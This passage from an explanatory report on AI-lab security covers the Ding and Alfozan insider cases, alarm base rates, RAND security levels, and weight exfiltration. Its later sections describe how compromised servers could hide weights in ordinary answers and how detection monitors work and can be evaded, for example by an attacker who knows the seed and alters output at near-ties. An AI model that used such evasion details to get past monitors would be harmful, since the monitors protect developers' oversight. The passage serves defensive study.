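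The evidence about the Chinese state also dates from that autumn. A Zhisuan presentation cited national policies that encouraged AI development. In December, Ding prepared an application to a Shanghai talent programme that said his product would help China match international levels of computing infrastructure. An internal memo from the same month shows that Zhisuan hoped to sell to government agencies and state-controlled universities.

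Google noticed him on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second personal account while in China. Six days later he told a company investigator that he wanted the files as a record of his own work and had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything. The following week he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and he resigned on 26 December.

Three days after the resignation, Google learned that Ding had appeared in Beijing as the head of Zhisuan. It cut off his access, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when Ding was in China, and the colleague said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight.

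At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not treated the documents as secrets. According to *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (Poritz, 2026), they said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them and that Google labelled its confidential material incoherently. Prosecutors said Google had restricted the secrets named in the charges to staff who needed them for their work. The defence also told jurors that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. In January 2026 the jury convicted him of seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage.

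### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

In April 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case against Ding if it had involved a different country, but he let it go ahead (Law360, *USA v. Ding*). After the trial, he rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly kept people of Chinese descent off the jury (Eslinger, 2026, *Ex-Google Worker Can't Get AI Secrets Retrial Over Jury Picks*). On 29 June 2026, he refused to overturn the theft convictions but put off deciding whether the government had proved that Ding intended to benefit China's government (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*).

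That decision depended largely on dates. The charged thefts took place between May 2022 and the spring of 2023. The presentation, the talent application and the plan to sell to state bodies came later, between September and December 2023. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria said at a hearing before the ruling that it was very hard to conclude from what Ding did in September or October that he had a particular intent in April.

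Prosecutors answered that a reasonable jury could infer a plan to work with Chinese state bodies as far back as May 2022. They also argued that Ding's download of the stolen files to his own laptop in December 2023 was part of one continuing crime, and that evidence of his intent existed by then. Chhabria replied that the theft was complete in April and that prosecutors had never argued to the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

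On 20 August 2026 Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes his central finding, that the evidence could not show that Ding "knew or intended during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that he would benefit the Chinese government. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge also found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to hand trade secrets to an official. Miller's *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (2026) reports that Chhabria called the case a "rare criminal trial" in which the government won a conviction without enough evidence on one element.

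So the acquittal was partly due to how prosecutors presented the case. If they had described the December download as a separate theft, the jury would at least have had an act and an intent from the same month. That probably would not have satisfied Chhabria, because a start-up founder who hopes to win government customers is mostly trying to benefit himself.

Prosecutors had more evidence against Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at GE Power. According to Midpage's *United States v. Zheng* (2024), he hid turbine files inside other files and sent them to a partner in China while starting businesses there, and he sought money and partnerships from Chinese government bodies and universities. A jury convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, but not of several other charges.

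On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than twelve months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months and that the judge thought it too low. He called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" to take Google's property. Prosecutors had asked for 70 months in prison and the defence for three months of home confinement, according to Soha's Vietnamese report *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine.

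Ding is appealing his conviction. The Justice Department can appeal the acquittals because a judge overturned a jury's verdict, but The Next Web reported in August that the department had not said whether it would. The State Department has meanwhile sanctioned Ding's business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Sanctions don't require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, so they don't supply the proof missing from the criminal case.

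### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a small recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and installed it about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments.

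The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen with American permanent residence, had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors say cameras recorded him near the room on several dates, although he was not authorised to attend meetings there. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) describes footage of him planting a device on 5 October. If that date is right, the footage was recorded after OpenAI had found the first device.

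The device was a Seeed Studio XIAO ESP32-S3, a thumb-sized board with a microphone and a memory card, made by a company in China, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). Hobbyists worldwide buy such boards cheaply, so the manufacturer's location is no evidence of who wanted the recordings.

Senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but prosecutors accuse Alfozan only of using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, an offence that carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. OpenAI said it had no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

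The suspicion of a state link comes from his Saudi contacts. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that, according to prosecutors, he was often in touch with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him for an AI initiative in the kingdom. He was also applying to a leadership programme run by a foundation in Riyadh. Investigators reported that a folder called "Saudi Gov Docs" had been accessed, and that Alfozan had queried an internal OpenAI tool about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and HUMAIN, the state AI company.

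When agents arrested Alfozan, he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The Saudi consulate offered to pay whatever bond the court set, which the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, compared to "a complete blank check". On 19 October Tse kept him in jail as a flight risk.

His lawyers offered ordinary explanations for most of this, none of which covers the device in the conference room. They said his wife had to leave the country by 12 October under immigration rules, he was about to start parental leave, and he had made 20 trips between the two countries in five years. They also said electronic devices at his home monitored heat, water use and the cat's litter box. In a November filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), his lawyer wrote that the engineer had "no special or covert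 ties to the Saudi government" and had given investigators access to his phone.

In mid-November, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On 23 November they told the court that his computer held hundreds of audio files, including recordings of dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, many involving what "may be trade secrets". They said he had labelled the files by date and subject, used AI to transcribe some, and apparently uploaded at least some to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of a confidential document that looked like the terms of a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

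According to the dates in that filing, the device found on 30 September had been in place for only two days, so it can't have made recordings throughout the month. Those recordings must have come from another device, an earlier installation or a phone.

Tse changed his mind on 24 November and ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), prosecutors objected that the defence was treating an unfinished investigation as complete. The next day they asked the court to revoke the release, and KQED reported that a hearing on the request was due on 3 December. His trial was set for 20 January 2027, though the defence planned to seek a delay.

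Alfozan's contacts are about as consistent with looking for a senior job in Saudi Arabia as with working for its government. A message asking for particular information, or evidence that someone else could open the Dropbox folder, would help distinguish the two explanations. Prosecutors had announced neither by late November.

### How a company notices

Google's defences, as prosecutors described them, were fairly good. Its network logged file transfers, and software and analysts looked for odd patterns. The system alerted the security team if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account logged in from another. Google also limited network access for staff travelling to China, Iran and North Korea.

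Ding's uploads went unnoticed for a year and a half, although Google had records of them all along. A search of his history quickly revealed the uploads, but Google ran it because it had learned about a conference in Beijing, not because of anything on its network. Logs seem much more useful for confirming a suspicion than for raising one, so a developer should keep them for years.

Download alarms compare people's activity with their own past activity or with that of colleagues in similar jobs. An engineer who suddenly opens files from four unfamiliar projects, or sends ten times the usual volume to a private account, stands out. Someone who copies files slowly can stay under the threshold. Others avoid the network altogether, for example by photographing a screen. This leaves no transfer in the log, although the log may still record that the document was opened. In February 2026 federal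 prosecutors in California charged three Iranian engineers with taking trade secrets about processors from Google and other technology companies. Prosecutors alleged that one defendant photographed a work computer's screen the night before a trip to Iran, and that the defendants looked at some of the material there. The charges were theft and obstruction, and did not include economic espionage.

Searchers can find a transmitting bug by its radio signal, but a recorder that only saves sound to a memory card gives off very little, so someone has to search the room physically, including behind the television. Corridor cameras can then help establish who had been there.

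Tips from colleagues, rivals and investors can reveal intentions that software can't detect. The employee who scanned Ding's badge knew something was wrong with Ding's account of his whereabouts, but Google learned of it only when investigators asked. People are more likely to speak up if they expect a fair inquiry and don't fear ruining a friend over a misunderstanding.

Many employers review a departing employee's last month or two of downloads, since people often take things shortly before they resign. In Ding's case, a ninety-day review would have caught the December uploads but missed the much larger set, which ended nearly eight months before he resigned. His signed statement that he had deleted everything was false, so it was useless as a check, though it did help prosecutors.

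### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, five of whom are spies, and an excellent alarm that flags 90 per cent of spies and only 1 per cent of innocent people. It will flag four or five of the spies and about 50 of the other 4,995 employees. Someone who sets off the alarm therefore has roughly a one in twelve chance of being a spy.

The problem comes from the rarity of spies, and small changes in the assumptions make a large difference.

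| Assumptions for 5,000 staff | Innocent people flagged | Spies flagged (average) | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five spies, 1% false alarms | 50 | 4.5 | 8% |
| One spy, 1% false alarms | 50 | 0.9 | 2% |
| Five spies, 0.1% false alarms | 5 | 4.5 | 47% |
| Five spies, then a second independent check as good as the first | 0.5 | 4.1 | 89% |

Nobody knows how many spies work at AI developers, and five in 5,000 is only an illustration. If there were none, the alarm would still flag 50 people, and a nervous security team could easily conclude that many spies worked there.

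The last row of the table is a partial solution, but the second check has to flag different innocent people from the first. An engineer who works at night and moves a lot of data for good reasons will set off both an odd-hours alarm and a large-download alarm, so combining the two adds little. Combining a download alarm with evidence of an undisclosed company abroad would be much stronger, because few innocent people have both. Google found that combination in Ding's case, but late and by luck.

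If the company ran the alarm every month, and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag more than 550 innocent employees at least once in a year. Investigators can handle this if they respond to each flag by quietly checking the records, but suspending everyone flagged would harm the company more than most spies would.

### Vetting by nationality

There is a reasonable case for giving extra scrutiny to employees from countries that spy on American companies. China's authorities can pressure an employee's relatives in China, whatever Article 7 of the intelligence law means, and an American-born engineer with no family abroad doesn't have that vulnerability. The United States already reserves most security clearances for citizens, and its export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export.

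The arithmetic partly supports this argument. Suppose that 1,000 of the 5,000 employees are Chinese nationals and that all five spies are among them, an assumption that favors the argument. Nationality alone would then flag 995 innocent people along with the five spies, which makes it a far worse test than the alarm. But applying the alarm only to this group would flag about ten innocent people instead of 50, and nearly one in three people flagged would be a spy.

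That gain would disappear if an intelligence service learned of the policy and recruited other people. A rule aimed at Chinese nationals would have missed Alfozan, who is Saudi, Xiaoqing Zheng, who was born in China but is an American citizen, and Abouammo, who held American and Lebanese citizenship. American employment law also limits such rules. It forbids most discrimination by national origin, and it generally protects permanent residents, as Ding and Alfozan both were, from rejection over their citizenship unless a law or government contract requires it.

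The US Justice Department focused on one country in November 2018, when it started the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes. MIT Technology Review counted 77 of the programme's cases in 2021, with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 per cent of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, partly because some lived in China and never came to court. Only about a quarter of the cases included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act.

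The prosecutions of academics did the most damage to the reputation of the US Justice Department's China Initiative. Many alleged undisclosed Chinese funding or jobs rather than theft. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineering professor in Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022. The department ended the initiative the following month. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no bias in the decisions to prosecute, but that grouping the cases under one label had created a harmful perception of bias.

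Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for a study published in 2023. About 72 per cent said they didn't feel safe as academic researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Frightened scientists may have been more likely to respond, and many who thought about leaving may stay. Even so, a small rise in departures could do more harm than a good deal of espionage, because scientists who leave take everything they know with them, legally and without copying any documents.

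AI developers are unusually exposed to this. MacroPolo, an American research group, estimated that in 2022, 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions had first degrees from China and 37 per cent had first degrees from America. One precedent is the case of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California. In 1950 the American authorities accused him of being a communist, took away his clearance and then held him in the country for five years. He went to China in 1955 and led the development of its ballistic missiles.

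A developer can get most of the benefit of vetting, at a lower cost, by vetting people according to what they can access. Few people need to handle the full weights or read every training recipe. The company can check the finances and outside jobs of everyone in that group, regardless of citizenship, and require a second person to approve large transfers. In Ding's case, 160,000 people could open some of the documents, so Google would first have had to identify which ones.

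## Breaking in to copy model weights

Linwei Ding took information from documents scattered across Google. Model weights are easier to guard because they form one enormous file that hardly anyone needs to read in full. A spy who can't recruit one of the few people with access has to break in to copy them.

### Where the weights sit

A developer keeps copies of a model's weights in several places. During training, the weights are on the computing cluster and in checkpoint storage. Researchers who study or fine-tune the finished model also need a copy. To serve customers, the developer loads the weights onto many machines, often in several data centres. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run some developers' models on their own hardware. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

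Customers never hold the weights file, and even a researcher who fine-tunes the model can do much of the work by sending data and receiving results through a software interface that keeps the weights hidden. The interface has to be designed carefully, because even a function that returns one weight at a time would let a script copy the whole model by calling it a trillion times. RAND noted in 2024 that many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings gave users the whole file.

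The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to model weights. Some insisted that weights are insecure unless access is limited to the low tens of people. Others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

### RAND's attack list and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, provides the standard vocabulary. It lists 38 ways to gain access to model weights and sorts them into nine classes. Four are ordinary hacking: exploiting a software flaw to run unauthorised code, stealing a login, breaking the system that checks logins, and bypassing that system, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a weaker server. Three others cover physical entry, eavesdropping (including on signals that equipment emits) and attacks through suppliers. The remaining two are pressure on people, such as bribery and extortion,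 and AI-specific methods, such as tampering with machine-learning software.

The 38 methods RAND lists range from a planted $180 USB cable, which can give an attacker full control of a device, to a military takeover. Many are mundane. Hackers got into the password company LastPass through media software on an employee's home computer, using a flaw that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. But RAND judged that eight of the methods were probably feasible only for attackers with capabilities like those of leading states.

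It then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights kept only on servers, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, interfaces that resist copying, decoys |
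| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

A leading agency may run more than a hundred SL4-type operations a year, but only a handful of the SL5 type. Whether SL4 would protect a particular model therefore depends on how badly a government wants that model. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would keep everyone out, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve SL5 in 2024.

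### What developers have reached

Evidence about developers' current security levels consists mostly of informal estimates and the companies' own statements. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and some were well behind. Her estimate is informed by her work with these companies' security staff, though her job is also to persuade the companies to improve their security.

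That month, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections called ASL-3. The name comes from Anthropic's own scale, which is separate from RAND's SL3. *Activating ASL3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. In the accompanying report, Anthropic wrote that the first version would "almost certainly not be perfect".

The policy behind ASL-3 covers criminals, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders", according to the text quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong. A government that recruited an engineer, or built a new attack for Anthropic, would fall outside the standard. The post argues that Anthropic probably does not meet even this standard. One difficulty is that Anthropic's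 models also run in other companies' data centres, where the weights can be no safer than those companies make them.

Anthropic has since raised its security ambitions. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the company's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the industry and says that protection against insiders should extend to the chief executive. The recommendation does not mean that Anthropic has reached SL4. The same year, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extended the framework to training methods and other know-how. It said only that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the framework's lower levels.

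None of these sources reports that a developer has reached SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the industry's best current practices fall short of SL5 and, on the present path, will probably still fall short when AI systems can automate AI research.

The task force published a first draft of its standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in March 2026. The standard is meant to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them switch it on within six months of deciding to. It is designed for an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Each enclave would have a physical limit on outgoing data, and anything too large for that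 limit would have to travel on an encrypted disk.

Working that way would be difficult. Thiergart and colleagues concede that it might rule out training one model across several sites, and they doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but it doesn't bind either company. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

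### How long a copy takes

The hypothetical trillion-weight model described earlier is one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A thief copying it at 100 megabits a second, the speed of a good home connection, would need about 22 hours.

| Outgoing rate | Time for 1 TB | Time for a half-size copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours |
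| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 50 days |
| 1 gigabyte a month | 83 years | 42 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 143 years |

The half-size copy is included because models still work fairly well with each weight rounded to four bits. A thief might also need only some of the weights. Many large models consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND thought that stealing a quarter of the weights might be enough to obtain dangerous capabilities. It therefore advised developers to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth of its size. On that assumption, a limit of 10 gigabytes a day would delay a thief by ten days instead of a hundred.

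The two slowest rates in the table come from RAND's examples. In one, researchers may run any code alongside the weights, but the machine sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. (RAND describes this as about 100 bits per second, but it is about 111 bytes per second, or nearly 900 bits.) In the other, each approved researcher's account has a monthly quota of one gigabyte, and there are at most 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 83 years to steal the full terabyte, but an intruder who hijacked all 50 accounts could take it in 20 months, or the useful tenth in two months.

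Limits on outbound data work well for weights because the file is much bigger than anything else staff need to send out, but they do little to protect trade secrets. A forty-page document on how to fix a failed training run might take up 100 kilobytes, which a thief could send out in 15 minutes under a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour.

The limit also has to apply to the total amount of data leaving the building. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and leaks a ten-thousandth of the model from each. For a one-terabyte model, each server would send 100 megabytes, which takes eight seconds at 100 megabits a second. No human could respond in time, and no single server would have sent an alarming amount.

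RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits are worth having. Some thought they were incredibly useful and barely inconvenienced legitimate users, while others called them both ineffective and harmful. Their value probably depends on the server. A research server can be restricted to sending out almost no data, but a server that answers customers has to send data all day, and AI companies often send out hundreds of gigabytes of answers daily. If a service sends out a terabyte a day, a leak of 10 gigabytes adds one per cent, which is easily hidden by normal day-to-day variation in traffic. Standard corporate monitoring may not be feasible at the volumes of traffic in AI data centres, according to FAI's *Data center security standards for AI*.

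### Defences that raise an alarm

A limit on outgoing data gives the security team more time to catch a theft and lets them monitor how much of its quota each account uses. If an account that normally uses a tenth of its quota starts using all of it every day, the team can investigate before most of the model has been copied out. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced what it called preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights.

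It also requires two people to authorise access to the weights. An intruder who has stolen one engineer's login then has to steal a second or trick a colleague into approving the request, and the colleague may ask the engineer about it in person. RAND recommended that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy. Security staff could then treat any copy without a recorded approval as a theft until someone explains it.

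A cheaper option is for the developer to leave a decoy file that looks like the weights of its next model in a place where no one has a reason to go, and have the system report anyone who opens it. The earlier arithmetic about spies showed how even a good alarm can overwhelm a security team with false alarms. A decoy mostly avoids that problem, since only backup software and the occasional curious employee would open it innocently. The file could also contain a mediocre model with a quirk that the developer would recognise if it turned up elsewhere, like a planted mistake in a decoy document.

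With confidential computing, the weights stay encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip. The chip must prove that it is running approved software before it receives the key. If an intruder has changed the software, the proof fails, which blocks the theft and reveals the attempt. In 2024, RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step but that it wasn't ready for everyday use.

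This protection still has gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the neighbouring general-purpose processor for some of it, and vendors don't promise that it will survive a physical attack. Current systems also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations into one that leaks data.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A compromised server could leak the weights more subtly by hiding them in its answers to customers. When "large" and "big" are almost equally likely to be the model's next word, the server could choose "large" to send a one and "big" to send a zero. The customer would see a normal answer, while an accomplice who collected enough answers could reconstruct the file.

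The defence relies on a model's random choices being repeatable. The model scores every possible next token, and the server adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. Anyone who has the model, the prompt and the seed can rerun the choice on a trusted machine and see whether the server sent the right token. Checking an answer takes less computing time than generating it, because a model can process a finished text three to ten times faster than it can write one.

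Honest servers fail the check too, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, which can change the chosen token when two are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues measured how likely each token was given the seed and this ordinary noise, then calculated how much an attacker could leak without standing out. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, they cut the leakable information to under 0.5 per cent. A one-terabyte theft that would take about a day through a busy service would then take more than 200 days. Their abstract gives a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, or ten million false alarms per billion tokens, but their main text gives 0.01 per cent, or 100,000.

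Keri Warr of Anthropic, a co-author of that study, also co-wrote a follow-up in October 2026. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a monitor that adds up weak evidence of dishonesty over many of a server's responses. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, grows when a response contains a mismatch that rounding can't easily explain, and shrinks when it doesn't. The researchers use honest traffic to calibrate the score so that, on average, it doesn't grow when the server is honest. The chance that such a score ever reaches 200, which sets off the alarm, is at most one in 200, however long the monitor runs. After an allowance for calibration errors, the chance that an honest server ever triggers the alarm is at most 1 per cent.

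They tested it on four models, with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 responses for each setting. It caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 responses, and never flagged ordinary traffic. In the same test, the 2025 rule missed all of these attacks and flagged every ordinary stream, because it looked for tokens that the model ranked low. The attacker picked only from the top of the ranking, whereas rounding errors in ordinary traffic sometimes produced lower-ranked tokens. The comparison is a little harsh on that rule, since the 2025 team hadn't said how to combine warnings over time and Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues raised the alarm at the first dangerous token.

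An attacker who knows the seed can do better by altering the output only at near-ties, where honest servers also make errors. At 0.026 bits per token, the monitor caught such an attacker in every stream on one Qwen model, but on another it never caught one at 0.030. At the higher rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, or about nine months of output from a service producing a trillion tokens a day. The thief would also have to control every server and collect every answer. But leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take fewer than 9,000 tokens, the length of a few long answers. If that key unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights somewhere else, the thief may not need to leak the weights themselves through the model's answers.

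Both teams used open models with at most about 32 billion weights, so frontier models may behave differently. The 2026 monitor also needs recalibrating whenever the software or the mix of customers' prompts changes, and both change often at a large AI company.

### Known intrusions

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an online forum in early 2023 and stolen details from OpenAI employees' discussions of their latest technology. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but not the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Employees' technical discussions can still reveal training methods.

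In October 2024, OpenAI reported that a suspected China-based group it calls SweetSpecter had sent emails to its employees, posing as ChatGPT users with a technical problem. Opening the attached file would have installed software that let the hackers control the computer and take screenshots. OpenAI said its filters kept the messages out of employees' work accounts, and it reported no theft. Mahmood cites the episode as evidence of state-backed targeting, but "China-based", like the wording of the White House memo, gives only a location. Beijing routinely denies involvement in hacking.

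In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had broken into Mixpanel, a supplier that analysed the use of OpenAI's website for developers. The attacker took the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers. OpenAI said that its own systems were not breached and that no conversations, passwords or API keys had leaked. The stolen data would not help anyone run a model, but it could help an attacker write convincing phishing emails to those customers.

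Leading-edge model weights have leaked without a break-in at least once, and arguably twice, according to RAND. Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked one of its models. Neither leak has a known link to a government.

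### The claim of regular theft

No government, court or developer has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The claim that it happens regularly, which Mahmood repeats, comes from interviews that the consultancy Gladstone AI published in 2025. Employees of American developers told Gladstone they believed foreign states were taking weights. They also described a joke among researchers that their company was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did.

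Mahmood gives no date for the claim and names no company or model. The employees may have been repeating each other, and a researcher who trains models wouldn't necessarily know what the security team has found. The people who would know may not be free to talk. Mahmood cites reports that AI companies discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about serious weaknesses, and links OpenAI's firing of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner to his warnings about security. OpenAI has said that his warnings did not lead to his dismissal.

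The lack of a confirmed case is also weak evidence that no theft has occurred. Many of RAND's government experts said that the great majority of advanced state operations they knew of had never become public. A developer that discovered a theft might also have no duty to announce it. California's AI safety law, SB 53, requires developers to report the theft of weights to the state only if it results in death or injury. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition of "critical safety incident" that would include any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights.

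There is reason to doubt that such thefts happen "regularly", since they would have to go unnoticed or stay secret repeatedly at several companies. By Mahmood's own account, Chinese developers have also gone to great trouble to imitate American models by collecting their answers, which they would have less reason to do if they had the weights. An intelligence service could still have stolen a model for its own hackers without telling Chinese developers. The public evidence fits one or two thefts of that kind about as well as none.

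### Recognising a stolen model

The owner of a stolen model has nothing to examine if the model runs only inside an intelligence agency. If the thief releases it or sells access to it, the owner can look for a model fingerprint, a measurable trait that shows one model was derived from another. The thief can slightly change almost every weight by training the model a little further, so a simple comparison of the files won't be enough, and the fingerprint has to survive that training.

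A dispute between two Chinese companies in July 2025 shows the difficulty. An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's newly released Pangu Pro was derived from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the weights varied in the attention part of each layer, where the model relates words to one another. It then plotted this variation across the layers of each model and found that the two curves had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 is a perfect match. It argued that further training would change the individual weights but largely preserve the curve.

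Huawei's AI lab denied the charge, saying that it had not built Pangu Pro by further training another company's model and that it had followed the licences for the open-source code it used. Members of the Pangu team objected that the same test gave correlations above 0.8 for other pairs of models that nobody suspected of copying. Another anonymous writer, who claimed to work on Pangu, then alleged that a team at Huawei had passed off other companies' models as its own.

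The team's objection is serious. A correlation of 0.927 is hard to interpret without knowing how unrelated models score, and models with similar designs and training methods may well produce similar curves. HonestAGI would have needed to compare many independently trained models and show that Pangu and Qwen were much more alike than other pairs. Huawei could have settled the matter with its early checkpoints, because a model built from Qwen would have resembled Qwen from the start, while one trained from scratch would have begun with random weights.

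Even a perfect match would not have shown a break-in, because Alibaba had put Qwen 2.5-14B online for anyone to download and adapt. The dispute was about credit and honesty. A match with an American model whose weights were never released would be far more serious. It would mean someone had copied the weights, though the culprit could be a hacker, an employee or a careless customer, with or without a government behind them.

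If the suspect company sells only its model's answers, outsiders can't examine the weights and have to test the model's behaviour. A similar style is weak evidence of theft, since a model trained on another model's answers picks up its habits and sometimes calls itself by the other's name. A developer can prepare a better test by training its model to give an unusual reply to a secret string of characters. An imitator who collected ordinary answers would almost certainly never have seen that reply, so a model that gives it probably contains copied weights. The developer can also mark each copy differently, so that a match would show which copy leaked. Mistral's chief executive said that the copy of its model leaked in 2024 carried a watermark.

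## Copying a model by collecting its answers

A company that copies a model by collecting its answers doesn't need access to the weights, so the defences around them don't stop it. It needs accounts, a list of questions and somewhere to store the replies. Anthropic alone has attributed more than 200 million exchanges with its model, Claude, to Chinese developers that it says were collecting answers this way.

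### Learning from probabilities and from text

Distillation started as a way for developers to shrink their own models. In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google described in 2015, a large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and training software adjusts a smaller "student" until its probabilities match the teacher's.

Suppose the models have to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". The teacher gives Canberra 90 per cent, Sydney 8 and Melbourne 2, while the student gives them 50, 40 and 10. The software measures the mismatch with a number called the loss:

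loss = −Σ p(w) ln q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum runs over all the words. The student's loss is 0.74. It would fall to 0.38, the lowest possible value, if the student copied the teacher's probabilities exactly. The probabilities the teacher gives to wrong answers are useful too, because they show the student that Sydney is a more plausible wrong answer than Melbourne. Hinton and his colleagues flattened both sets of probabilities before comparing them, so that these small differences would affect the loss more.

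A customer of an API usually sees only text. In this example the reply would probably be "Canberra", and the student's loss on it is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. For a longer answer, the software adds up the loss on each token y, given the prompt and all the earlier tokens:

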